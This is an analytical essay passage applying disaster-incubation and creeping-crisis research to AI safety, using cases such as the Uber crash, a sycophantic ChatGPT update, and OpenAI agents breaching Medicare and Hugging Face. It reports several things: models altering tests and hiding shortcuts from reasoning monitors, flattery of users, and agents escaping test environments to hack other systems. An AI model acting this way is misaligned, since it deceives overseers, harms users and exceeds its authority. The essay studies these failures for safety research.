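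| A second person in the car | Removed that person in autumn 2017 | A new tablet made it easier to record events, and Uber could run more cars |

Each decision made safety depend more on the one remaining operator. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its own system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably slightly overstates how well the system would have performed.

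Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months, but they gave little warning of this one. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, 25 times from behind, and none of the 37 involved a test car hitting a person.

The rear-end crashes may have been a decoy phenomenon, since a company whose cars keep getting hit from behind has a reason to make them brake less suddenly. According to Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Uber reportedly justified its limits on emergency braking as a way to avoid surprising other road users. The limits also came a few days after a new target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, so passengers' comfort may have mattered more. The NTSB does not connect the earlier crashes with the braking rules.

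Phone use was a much better warning. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, although managers seldom looked at recordings from the in-car cameras. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, treating the problem as worker carelessness, the usual explanation of accidents before Turner. But the 18 cases also conflicted with an assumption behind the programme, that a person can watch a car drive itself for hours and stay alert. Midway through the same period, Uber reduced the number of people in the car from two to one.

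Different parts of the company also made different assumptions about pedestrians. The training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators regularly met jaywalkers during tests, but the software made no allowance for them. Macrae found weak channels of communication between operators and developers, so this looks like a variable disjunction of information within one company. However, the software's designers must have known that people jaywalk, and more likely they were relying on the operator to deal with it.

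Macrae, who had earlier applied Turner's theory to the Mid Staffordshire hospitals, compared 48 reports on the crash by much the same method as Turner's. Macrae sorted the sources of risk into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, cultural and epistemic (concerning what people know). One epistemic problem was "learning lag", in which an organisation produces surprising events faster than its staff can study them. In one near miss a test car drove on the pavement, and in another a car almost caused a collision. Reportedly, nobody reviewed either event for several days, until an experienced manager pursued them and objected that Uber was running more cars than it could learn from. A few days before Herzberg died, a manager advised colleagues, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

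Learning lag resembles Rudolph and Repenning's backlog of interruptions more than Turner's misread events, because the staff mainly needed time. As a remedy, Macrae proposes testing no faster than an organisation can learn from it.

The manager evidently understood at least part of the danger, so Turner's model applies to the warning only if Uber's leaders did not understand it. The evidence about the leaders is fairly thin, as nearly half of Macrae's sources are news reports, many of which rely on people inside the company. The NTSB's findings are firmer and support Turner on one important point, that Uber did not adequately recognise how easily its operators would stop paying attention.

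### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published within a week, is unusually frank about the warning the company set aside.

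The update combined several changes that had each looked useful. One added a reward for responses that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Experienced staff also tried it by hand, as they did before every launch, and some of them said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so managers had to weigh good results against a concern that nobody had measured. They decided to release the update on the basis of those results.

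Boisjoly was in a similar position the night before *Challenger* flew, when he could not quantify his worry about the cold. But OpenAI's figures were also misleading. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well in a trial that asks users what they like. The trial could not distinguish a more helpful model from a more flattering one, and the managers took its result as reassurance. Turner would call it a false assumption that users' approval meant the update was good for them.

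OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three OpenAI employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss it. The newspaper's investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

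The case fits Turner better if the testers reported only a vague unease, because the managers then misread a faint sign. If the testers named the problem and the managers understood them, the managers knowingly accepted the risk, and their decision falls outside the incubation network. Both versions could be partly true, since the testers may have discussed sycophancy among themselves while the managers heard only that something felt off. That would be closer to Vaughan's structural secrecy.

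Earlier signs came in March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign propaganda and child exploitation, but not for signs of mental distress. They had, in Turner's phrase, agreed to neglect the same kind of consideration. The idea of measuring sycophancy was not new, since a competitor, Anthropic, had developed a test for it in 2022.

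The withdrawal also dealt only with the update that users were complaining about, and left a milder form of the same problem in place. OpenAI went back to the version it had released in March, but Altman described "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, as too sycophantic. The company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused or worsened a crisis, and not all of them involved the April update. In August OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5, which outside researchers found safer. Two months later, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users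 by 5 per cent by the end of the year. By then the company could no longer claim to be unaware of the risk. Turner's model may therefore help to explain what happened in April, but competing priorities better explain any later failure.

### When a penalty hides the problem

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for misbehaviour, including shortcuts that let a model score well without doing the task properly. For instance, a model might alter a test so that its faulty program passes.

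*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The fall could be misleading. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts both before and after a penalty, but mentions 90 of them before and only 40 afterwards. Anyone who counts the mentions will think the problem has more than halved, but the model is taking just as many shortcuts and leaving 60 unmentioned instead of 10. Similarly, if a manager at the flour mill fined workers for every report of dust, reports could fall without any reduction in dust.

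A penalty on written reasoning can stop evidence of a problem from appearing at all, which goes beyond anything in Turner's cases. The Coal Board misread the letters about the tip at Aberfan, but the letters stayed in the files and the tribunal could read them later. If the evidence never appears, nobody has the information that people might otherwise have failed to appreciate, and more careful reading won't help.

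Google, however, noticed the warning. It could publish both figures only because it had some way of detecting shortcuts that the model did not mention. Without that second measurement, the training run would have looked like a success, so the case is a near miss. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Finding out late and telling others late

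In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The people responsible for the portal therefore could not respond for about three months.

The government simply lacked the information. Whether OpenAI also missed a warning depends on when its staff learned of the breach. If they learned of it shortly before they reported it, they had failed to notice what their agent was doing. If they had known since June, they had withheld the information from the people who most needed it. Turner's model would explain a failure to notice the breach much better than a failure to share what they knew.

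Both kinds of delay occurred in other incidents that year. In July an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that the intrusion went on for days and that OpenAI noticed only after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that employees had known for weeks.

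The wiki incident closely resembled the attack on Hugging Face, so it could have been a warning to OpenAI, as the near miss at Leominster was to the haulier in the Hixon collision. But the employees knew about it "for weeks" before early September, which may mean they found out after July. In that case, nobody could have used it as a warning. An investigator would need to know when each person learned of the incident, because a list of incidents in the order they occurred would make OpenAI look better informed than it may have been.

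### A risk report that fell behind

In the remaining case, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report in August 2026 on the risks from its own systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report in November and found that it understated how much the company's research was speeding up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from using AI in the research itself.

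A developer that misjudges this pace may also misjudge how long it has to prepare. If a safety team expects a dangerous ability to appear in twelve months but progress is twice as fast as expected, the team has six months to prepare.

The pattern resembles Turner's incubation period, in which conditions change faster than beliefs about them. It is less clear why the August report's estimate was too low. Anthropic had the information, since METR worked from its internal data. Anthropic's staff may have misread the data or preferred a cautious estimate of something difficult to measure. The company removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations.

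Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A quick response to a correction usually suggests that ignorance had prevented earlier action, but the timing here is only weak evidence that METR changed anybody's mind. Anthropic attributed the decision to what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models.

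### Two attempts to apply disaster research to AI

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* brings Vaughan's idea to AI companies. Its authors identify four mechanisms that let standards slip, and they illustrate them with *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in 2018 and 2019 because software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Barkett and colleagues think all four mechanisms are at work in AI development:

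| Mechanism | Past example | Sign in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA's delayed launch schedule | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes a safety test look like a delay |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttle flights that returned safely | Good test results and trouble-free use count as evidence that the next model will be safe |
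| Structural secrecy | Faults that Three Mile Island's operators handled informally | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Weakened independent oversight | Boeing employees who did much of the regulator's certification work | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety rules |

Their evidence for the AI column is uneven. They cite four works for the claim that people who urge caution now have to prove their case. Three of these, a 2014 book, a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race and a work from 2018, are too old to show how today's developers decide on a release. OpenAI's account of April 2025 is much better evidence because it describes one such decision from the inside.

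The METR case is mixed evidence for the paper's claim about oversight. An outside body gained access to a developer's internal data and publicly contradicted the developer, which is more independence than the paper's description suggests. However, the developer controlled how much of the evidence the public could see.

Barkett and colleagues also admit that AI developers are much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. They argue that awareness does not help while the structures stay the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

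*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that safety belongs to a whole system of people, rules and machines, so no score for the model alone can establish it. AUC is a common measure of how accurately a program sorts cases, and the title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars. The paper describes six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn: they perceive risk badly, reward the wrong things, always rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and leave responsibility with operators or users.

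Kroll and colleagues use Uber as their example of the last failing. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, although the driving software had also failed. Kroll and colleagues borrow the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

Another of their examples fits Turner's description unusually well. An American health care program selected patients for extra help by predicting how much their care would cost. Health care spending in the United States has been lower for Black patients than for others with the same illnesses, so the program underestimated how sick Black patients were. Its developers had worried about bias and looked for it, but did not see that they had introduced it by choosing to predict cost.

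Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, fits Turner's description less well. About two and a half years before the collapse, its risk staff found that rising interest rates would endanger its bonds. They then changed the assumptions in the model that had produced this result, so somebody must have understood the result well enough to want a different one.

Kroll and colleagues cite Turner for the idea that disasters incubate, but they summarise past catastrophes as cases where people knew about the hazards and did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. That is closer to the creeping crisis framework. Their account of AI companies also relies on symptoms such as safety reviewers who can't veto a release, but they don't say which companies have many of these symptoms or how often they occur.

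### Should researchers study risk from advanced AI at all?

The two papers agree that organisations matter more than most AI safety research has assumed, but they disagree about which dangers deserve study. Barkett and colleagues accept that very capable systems may be dangerous, and warn that a large enough failure might leave nobody able to recover or learn from it. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about hypothetical future inventions and about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. They argue that such questions distract people from harm already happening, and that nobody can assess a machine's safety apart from the setting in which people use it.

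The April 2025 update supports their worry about distraction. Before that launch, OpenAI's safety tests could block a release mainly over direct harm a malicious user might do. For its most advanced models, the company also checked for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It paid less attention to ordinary users who asked for personal advice. A developer can therefore prepare seriously for a catastrophe and still overlook a more mundane problem that affects many more people.

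But the Hugging Face incident is a reason not to rule out the other question. Barkett and colleagues point out that the agents were still under evaluation when they escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. No customer had misused them, and no employee had asked for a break-in. Better monitoring might have stopped it, as Kroll and colleagues would say, but after a real incident, which had happened by 2026, a researcher would also want to know why the agents behaved as they did and whether more capable ones would be harder to contain.

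Turner's work gives another reason not to exclude a class of hazards in advance. The Coal Board's engineers also had a sensible view of which parts of mining were dangerous, but it left out the waste tips. A field that agreed to ignore hazards from future AI systems would be safe only if those hazards turned out not to matter.

### How much the cases can prove

Selection on failure weakens all this evidence. Both papers draw their lessons from disasters, and the five cases here are known because something went wrong or somebody published an error. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. If its testers had said every one felt off, the managers would have learned very little from the testers' unease before the April launch. To find out whether that unease was a useful warning, a researcher would need the testers' comments on all the launches, including the successful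 ones.

Company reports add another difficulty because developers choose what to disclose and how to describe it. OpenAI's account of what its testers had flagged differs from what its employees told reporters. A count of known cases would also partly reflect how open each developer is, because developers that publish their mistakes give critics more material than those that keep quiet.

Barkett and colleagues suggest adding the testimony of safety researchers who have left AI companies, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. Independent accounts that agree on dates and events would be valuable. But people who resign over safety are not typical of the staff, and colleagues who thought the same decisions were reasonable have less reason to speak publicly.

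The most basic difficulty is that only the Uber case includes a death that investigators have traced back through the organisation. Advanced AI as a whole has not had the kind of disaster that ends Turner's sequence. Barkett and colleagues nevertheless write that the "pre-disaster period of AI development is still underway", which assumes that a disaster is coming. They are more careful in their limitations section, where they say that the evidence also fits organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. Kroll and colleagues point out that a lack of disasters would not settle the matter either.

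Individual decisions are easier to judge. Uber's reliance on a single attentive operator and OpenAI's trust in its user trial both fit Turner's account of false assumptions, regardless of how AI turns out in general. The Medicare breach and Anthropic's risk report may fit it too, but that depends on what people inside the companies understood and when.

### Warnings that developers acted on

Cases where a developer heeded a warning are harder to find, partly because they rarely become news. One possible example is from 2020, when OpenAI's staff became concerned about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide artificial companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the technology answered people with eating disorders or suicidal thoughts and found some of the answers disturbing. After a long internal debate, the two companies stopped working together, and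 in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say how much Krueger's warning contributed to the split. OpenAI later decided to lift the ban for adult users of ChatGPT.

Some of Uber's competitors kept a precaution that Uber gave up, which was to have two people in each test car. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a company affiliated with General Motors, did this. This shows that a competing developer could afford the second person, but not that Cruise had recognised a particular warning.

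After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car, let any employee ask for a halt to testing, and removed the one-second delay before braking. Its engineers also changed the frequency of their radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. They could therefore solve the interference that had justified switching it off, once doing so became important enough.

The technology industry already has a method for making some warnings hard to ignore. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Its main tool is an error budget, the amount of failure that managers agree in advance to tolerate. A service with a target of working 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds that limit, engineers can delay new features until it is reliable again. Senior managers can often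 overrule them, but this is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI similarly promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good and the only evidence against launching is the testers' judgement. That promise would have covered the warning OpenAI had just ignored. But managers will still have to decide how many uneasy testers are enough to stop a launch, whereas anyone can check a limit of 43 minutes.

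## Is the slow build-up of AI risk known but insufficiently addressed?

In the creeping crisis framework, authorities may understand a threat and still do too little about it. An investigator testing this explanation on AI would ask how much damage the technology could do (its threat potential), who is paying attention to that danger, and whether the response is adequate.

At least one essay has already applied both the creeping crisis framework and Turner's model to AI. *Drifting Into Failure or Directing Towards Success?* (2025) describes AI as a creeping crisis with a long incubation period, and matches Turner's seven features to recent developments. It is a post on the online forum LessWrong, which rejected it because an automated detector flagged it as probably written by a language model or with the help of one. Such detectors can be wrong. The essay's more serious weakness is that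 it treats the two models as one, so it doesn't examine whether the people in charge have failed to notice the danger or have noticed it and failed to act.

### A threat that could build up slowly

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People who write about such risks from AI usually imagine a sudden catastrophe in which a system far more intelligent than humans escapes control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

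The process starts with a disturbance, such as an error in one program, that spreads to the systems that depend on it. The effects reinforce one another, and beyond some threshold even a modest shock can bring down the whole network. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated videos and stories have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Governments watch nearly everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it fragile.

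Her triggering event resembles Turner's precipitating event, since both do great damage only because of what has already built up. But Turner's sequence ends with an inquiry, and after an unrecoverable collapse there would be nobody to hold one, or no institutions able to act on its findings.

The build-up is also less hidden than in Turner's cases. Researchers have studied manipulation, surveillance and job losses for years, mostly as separate social problems, but they may have missed how these problems could combine. The accumulative hypothesis therefore shares features with both models, because people know about each danger, as in a creeping crisis, but may misunderstand the combined risk, as in an incubation period.

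It is hard to test, though, because Kasirzadeh lists some considerations for setting the thresholds but leaves the values to other researchers. Without those values, nobody can say how close a society is to collapse. Other philosophers have still found the distinction useful. Vredenburgh draws on it in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that many people in AI safety consider too few of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

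In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like Kasirzadeh's include only feedback that makes things worse. People in these scenarios hardly resist, whereas English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also expects countries with different institutions to take different paths. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people's expectations of advanced AI could set off before the technology arrives. Such a change might redirect or stop AI development.

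His objection is a good one, but it depends on how strong the resistance is. Suppose AI adds 10 points of disruption a year, and a society collapses at 60. Without any resistance, it collapses in the sixth year. If public resistance removes 10 per cent of the existing disruption each year, it collapses in the ninth year. If resistance removes 20 per cent, the total never rises above 50, because at that level resistance removes as much as AI adds.

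Jedlička does not estimate how strong the opposition would be, and he concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting direct effect. He also accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for years before unrest interrupted them. Societies have often corrected their course, but he warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from the cases that turned out well.

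### Who is paying attention?

Many experts are paying attention to AI risk. In June 2026, a scientific panel that advises the United Nations warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, an article by a UN information service, the panel also found AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt".

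Experts are concerned about AI risk, but their knowledge of it is far less complete. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by mainly Chinese experts with some foreign contributors, finds that criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems already cause harm. But it says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are not understood well enough. The creeping crisis case studies found a similar gap in what experts knew about Covid-19 and migration.

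Experts may also give too little attention to harms that accumulate through ordinary use. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be sympathetic and harmless, but together the conversations make the person more suspicious. Li and colleagues argue that such harm gets overlooked because it has no dramatic moment, its cause is hard to establish, and testers can score a single answer much more easily than a change in someone's life. Their position paper does not measure how much attention each kind of risk gets, but the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering is a good example of what they mean.

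Most Americans are uneasy about how quickly AI is advancing. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of adults surveyed in February held that view, while only 2 per cent said AI was advancing too slowly. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats (71 per cent), Republicans (66 per cent) and independents (59 per cent) also thought it was advancing too quickly.

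These polls measure what people think about AI but not how much it matters to them. Someone may tell an interviewer that AI is moving too fast and never think about it when voting. People may also be thinking of their jobs or their children's homework rather than a catastrophe. Politicians can therefore see that most people support acting on AI and still feel little pressure to act.

The media cover the subject, though it is hard to say how steadily. Reporters uncovered several of the incidents at OpenAI, and news outlets on several continents carried the UN's warnings in 2026, but they did not all present the same danger. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald in July, *UN's Guterres warns AI outpacing oversight, urges global rules to protect children*, highlighted children in its headline. Coverage of speeches and break-ins also tends to stop when they are no longer news, although the threat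 continues to grow between such events.

Political attention rose during 2026. In March, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues wrote in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, that AI was still "a peripheral concern to decision-makers", but they expected that to change within two years. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

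The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the same standard must apply to artificial intelligence". He had already warned about AI's effects on jobs and security in 2017. But a Secretary-General can only ask governments to act, and those that could regulate the leading developers have been less eager than he is.

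### What governments and developers have done

Governments have taken some steps to address the threat. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists institutes that test AI models, safety frameworks that developers must sometimes adopt, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and updated national emergency plans. Authorities including the European Union and some US states have introduced reporting duties.

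Reporting duties can reduce the variable disjunction of information, because a regulator can compare incidents from several developers. However, a law that covers only incidents that did harm would leave out most near misses, which are often the least harmful warnings available. Guterres asked for more openness about both harmful incidents and near misses. In the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only public information, so it may have missed some arrangements, but it suggests that most of these governments could not yet learn much from each other's near misses.

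The same assessment found that most countries had made more progress on setting up institutions than on testing AI systems or checking whether developers keep their promises. The creeping crisis framework would predict this, since a new institute is visible and fairly cheap, while inspections burden powerful companies.

Britain's experience shows how a government can follow its own procedures carefully and still prepare too late. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If a danger were five years away and took four years to prepare for, officials would add it to the assessment in three years and finish preparing two years too late. The assessment also leaves out anything less likely than once in 100,000 years, although some forecasts put extreme risks from AI well above that level.

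Britain's planners also treat AI as a long-term influence on other risks, not as an emergency in its own right, which makes it harder to say who would be in charge of one. Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Which agency would notice, which would take the lead, and what law would let it shut the computers down? A government can find the gaps in its answers without predicting whether or when this will happen.

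Developers have made their own "if-then commitments", in which a company decides in advance to take certain precautions if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. The company then doesn't need to predict when the ability will appear. But companies set different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has crossed one. Mengesha and colleagues add that pressure to keep up with rivals tends to override voluntary restraint when nobody enforces it.

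Some governments have nevertheless moved towards voluntary measures. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September President Trump brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. Wilkinson and colleagues had already described a retreat in Europe, where the EU had shifted its emphasis from safety to competitiveness and the British government had promised to regulate AI but then concentrated on attracting American investment.

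### Competition and dependence

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that international efforts to govern AI have failed "not due to a lack of foresight" but because the main powers have too much to gain from developing the technology. The United States does not want a treaty that restricts its industry. China will not let outsiders inspect the confidential details of its models, so other countries could not easily check whether it was complying with an agreement. Each also fears what the other might do with a decisive lead.

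A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why understanding the danger may not be enough. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. A country that races gains 5 points, but the danger it creates costs both countries the same number of points:

| Cost to each country for every country that races | Result for each if both hold back | Result for each if both race | What a country gains by racing, whatever the other does |
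|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | +1 |
| 6 | 0 | −7 | −1 |

When the cost is 4, both countries would be better off if neither raced, yet each gains a point by racing, whatever the other does. They can agree completely about the danger and still race, so they need an agreement that each can check, and better information would not help. When the cost is 6, a country that understood the danger would stop on its own. If both kept racing, they would have misjudged the danger, and Turner's model would explain their behaviour better.

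Wilkinson and colleagues mostly describe the situation in which the cost is 4. But they also write that the costs of failing to govern AI are "still poorly understood", and that the diplomats who would have to negotiate an agreement are largely unaware of what AI might mean. So despite its claim about foresight, their paper also contains some evidence for misunderstanding.

Companies face a similar choice. The Brussels Times reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for AI development to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want it to continue at full speed. An executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, because a company that stops may lose its customers and staff to one that doesn't.

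Dependence affects countries that are not in the race. Many developing countries get their AI technology from the United States or China, and Wilkinson and colleagues write that they often care more about securing access than about writing their own rules. For example, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants at the Barbados summit where Guterres made his appeal wanted an international effort to keep the most advanced models under human control, but also shared pools of computer chips so that poorer countries could use more AI. Both requests are reasonable, but a government that needs the technology is less free to refuse a supplier's terms.

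### Is the response really insufficient?

A government could reply that its caution is sensible. Mengesha and colleagues report that experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. If the cost in the table is only 2, both countries benefit from going ahead, and strict limits would deprive people of useful technology for little reason. Li and colleagues also warn against assuming that frequent AI use is harmful, and cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

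Preparing early for the wrong danger can waste money too. Influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, and they were of little use when Covid-19 arrived.

Uncertainty about the danger is a better argument against strict limits on AI than against checks and reporting. Disagreement among experts is a reason to collect better evidence, and a government cannot collect it unless developers have to report what goes wrong. It would therefore be hard to use uncertainty to justify weak arrangements for sharing near misses.

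AI can still count as a creeping crisis, despite the objection that it now gets too much attention. The Security Council has debated it and most Americans are worried about its pace, but Boin and colleagues allow for attention to vary. A request for new rules within a year also falls short of the demand for immediate action that marks a full-blown crisis.

The high level of attention to AI risk casts more doubt on their explanation that responses fail for lack of attention than on their label. Attention has grown while several governments have moved towards lighter rules. Competition and dependence seem to explain this better than inattention does, much as dependence did in Groningen.

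If competition is the main obstacle, more warnings may achieve little. Wilkinson and colleagues think that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis, much as the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety. They recommend preparing for such a crisis by drafting treaties in advance and giving safety institutes the authority to respond. WannaCry is a reason for caution about expecting a crisis to bring change, because many computers were still vulnerable to the same attack two years later.

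Preparation has the advantage that governments don't have to agree about the danger first. Mengesha and colleagues rated the abilities a government would need in a range of imagined emergencies, from cyberattacks to a loss of control over an AI system, and compared several strategies, some more cautious than others. Mobilising institutions quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies. The result is tentative because the study rated only 13 of 65 abilities, with at most two raters for each. If a larger study confirmed it, a government that doubted the worst forecasts would have much the same first tasks as one that believed them.
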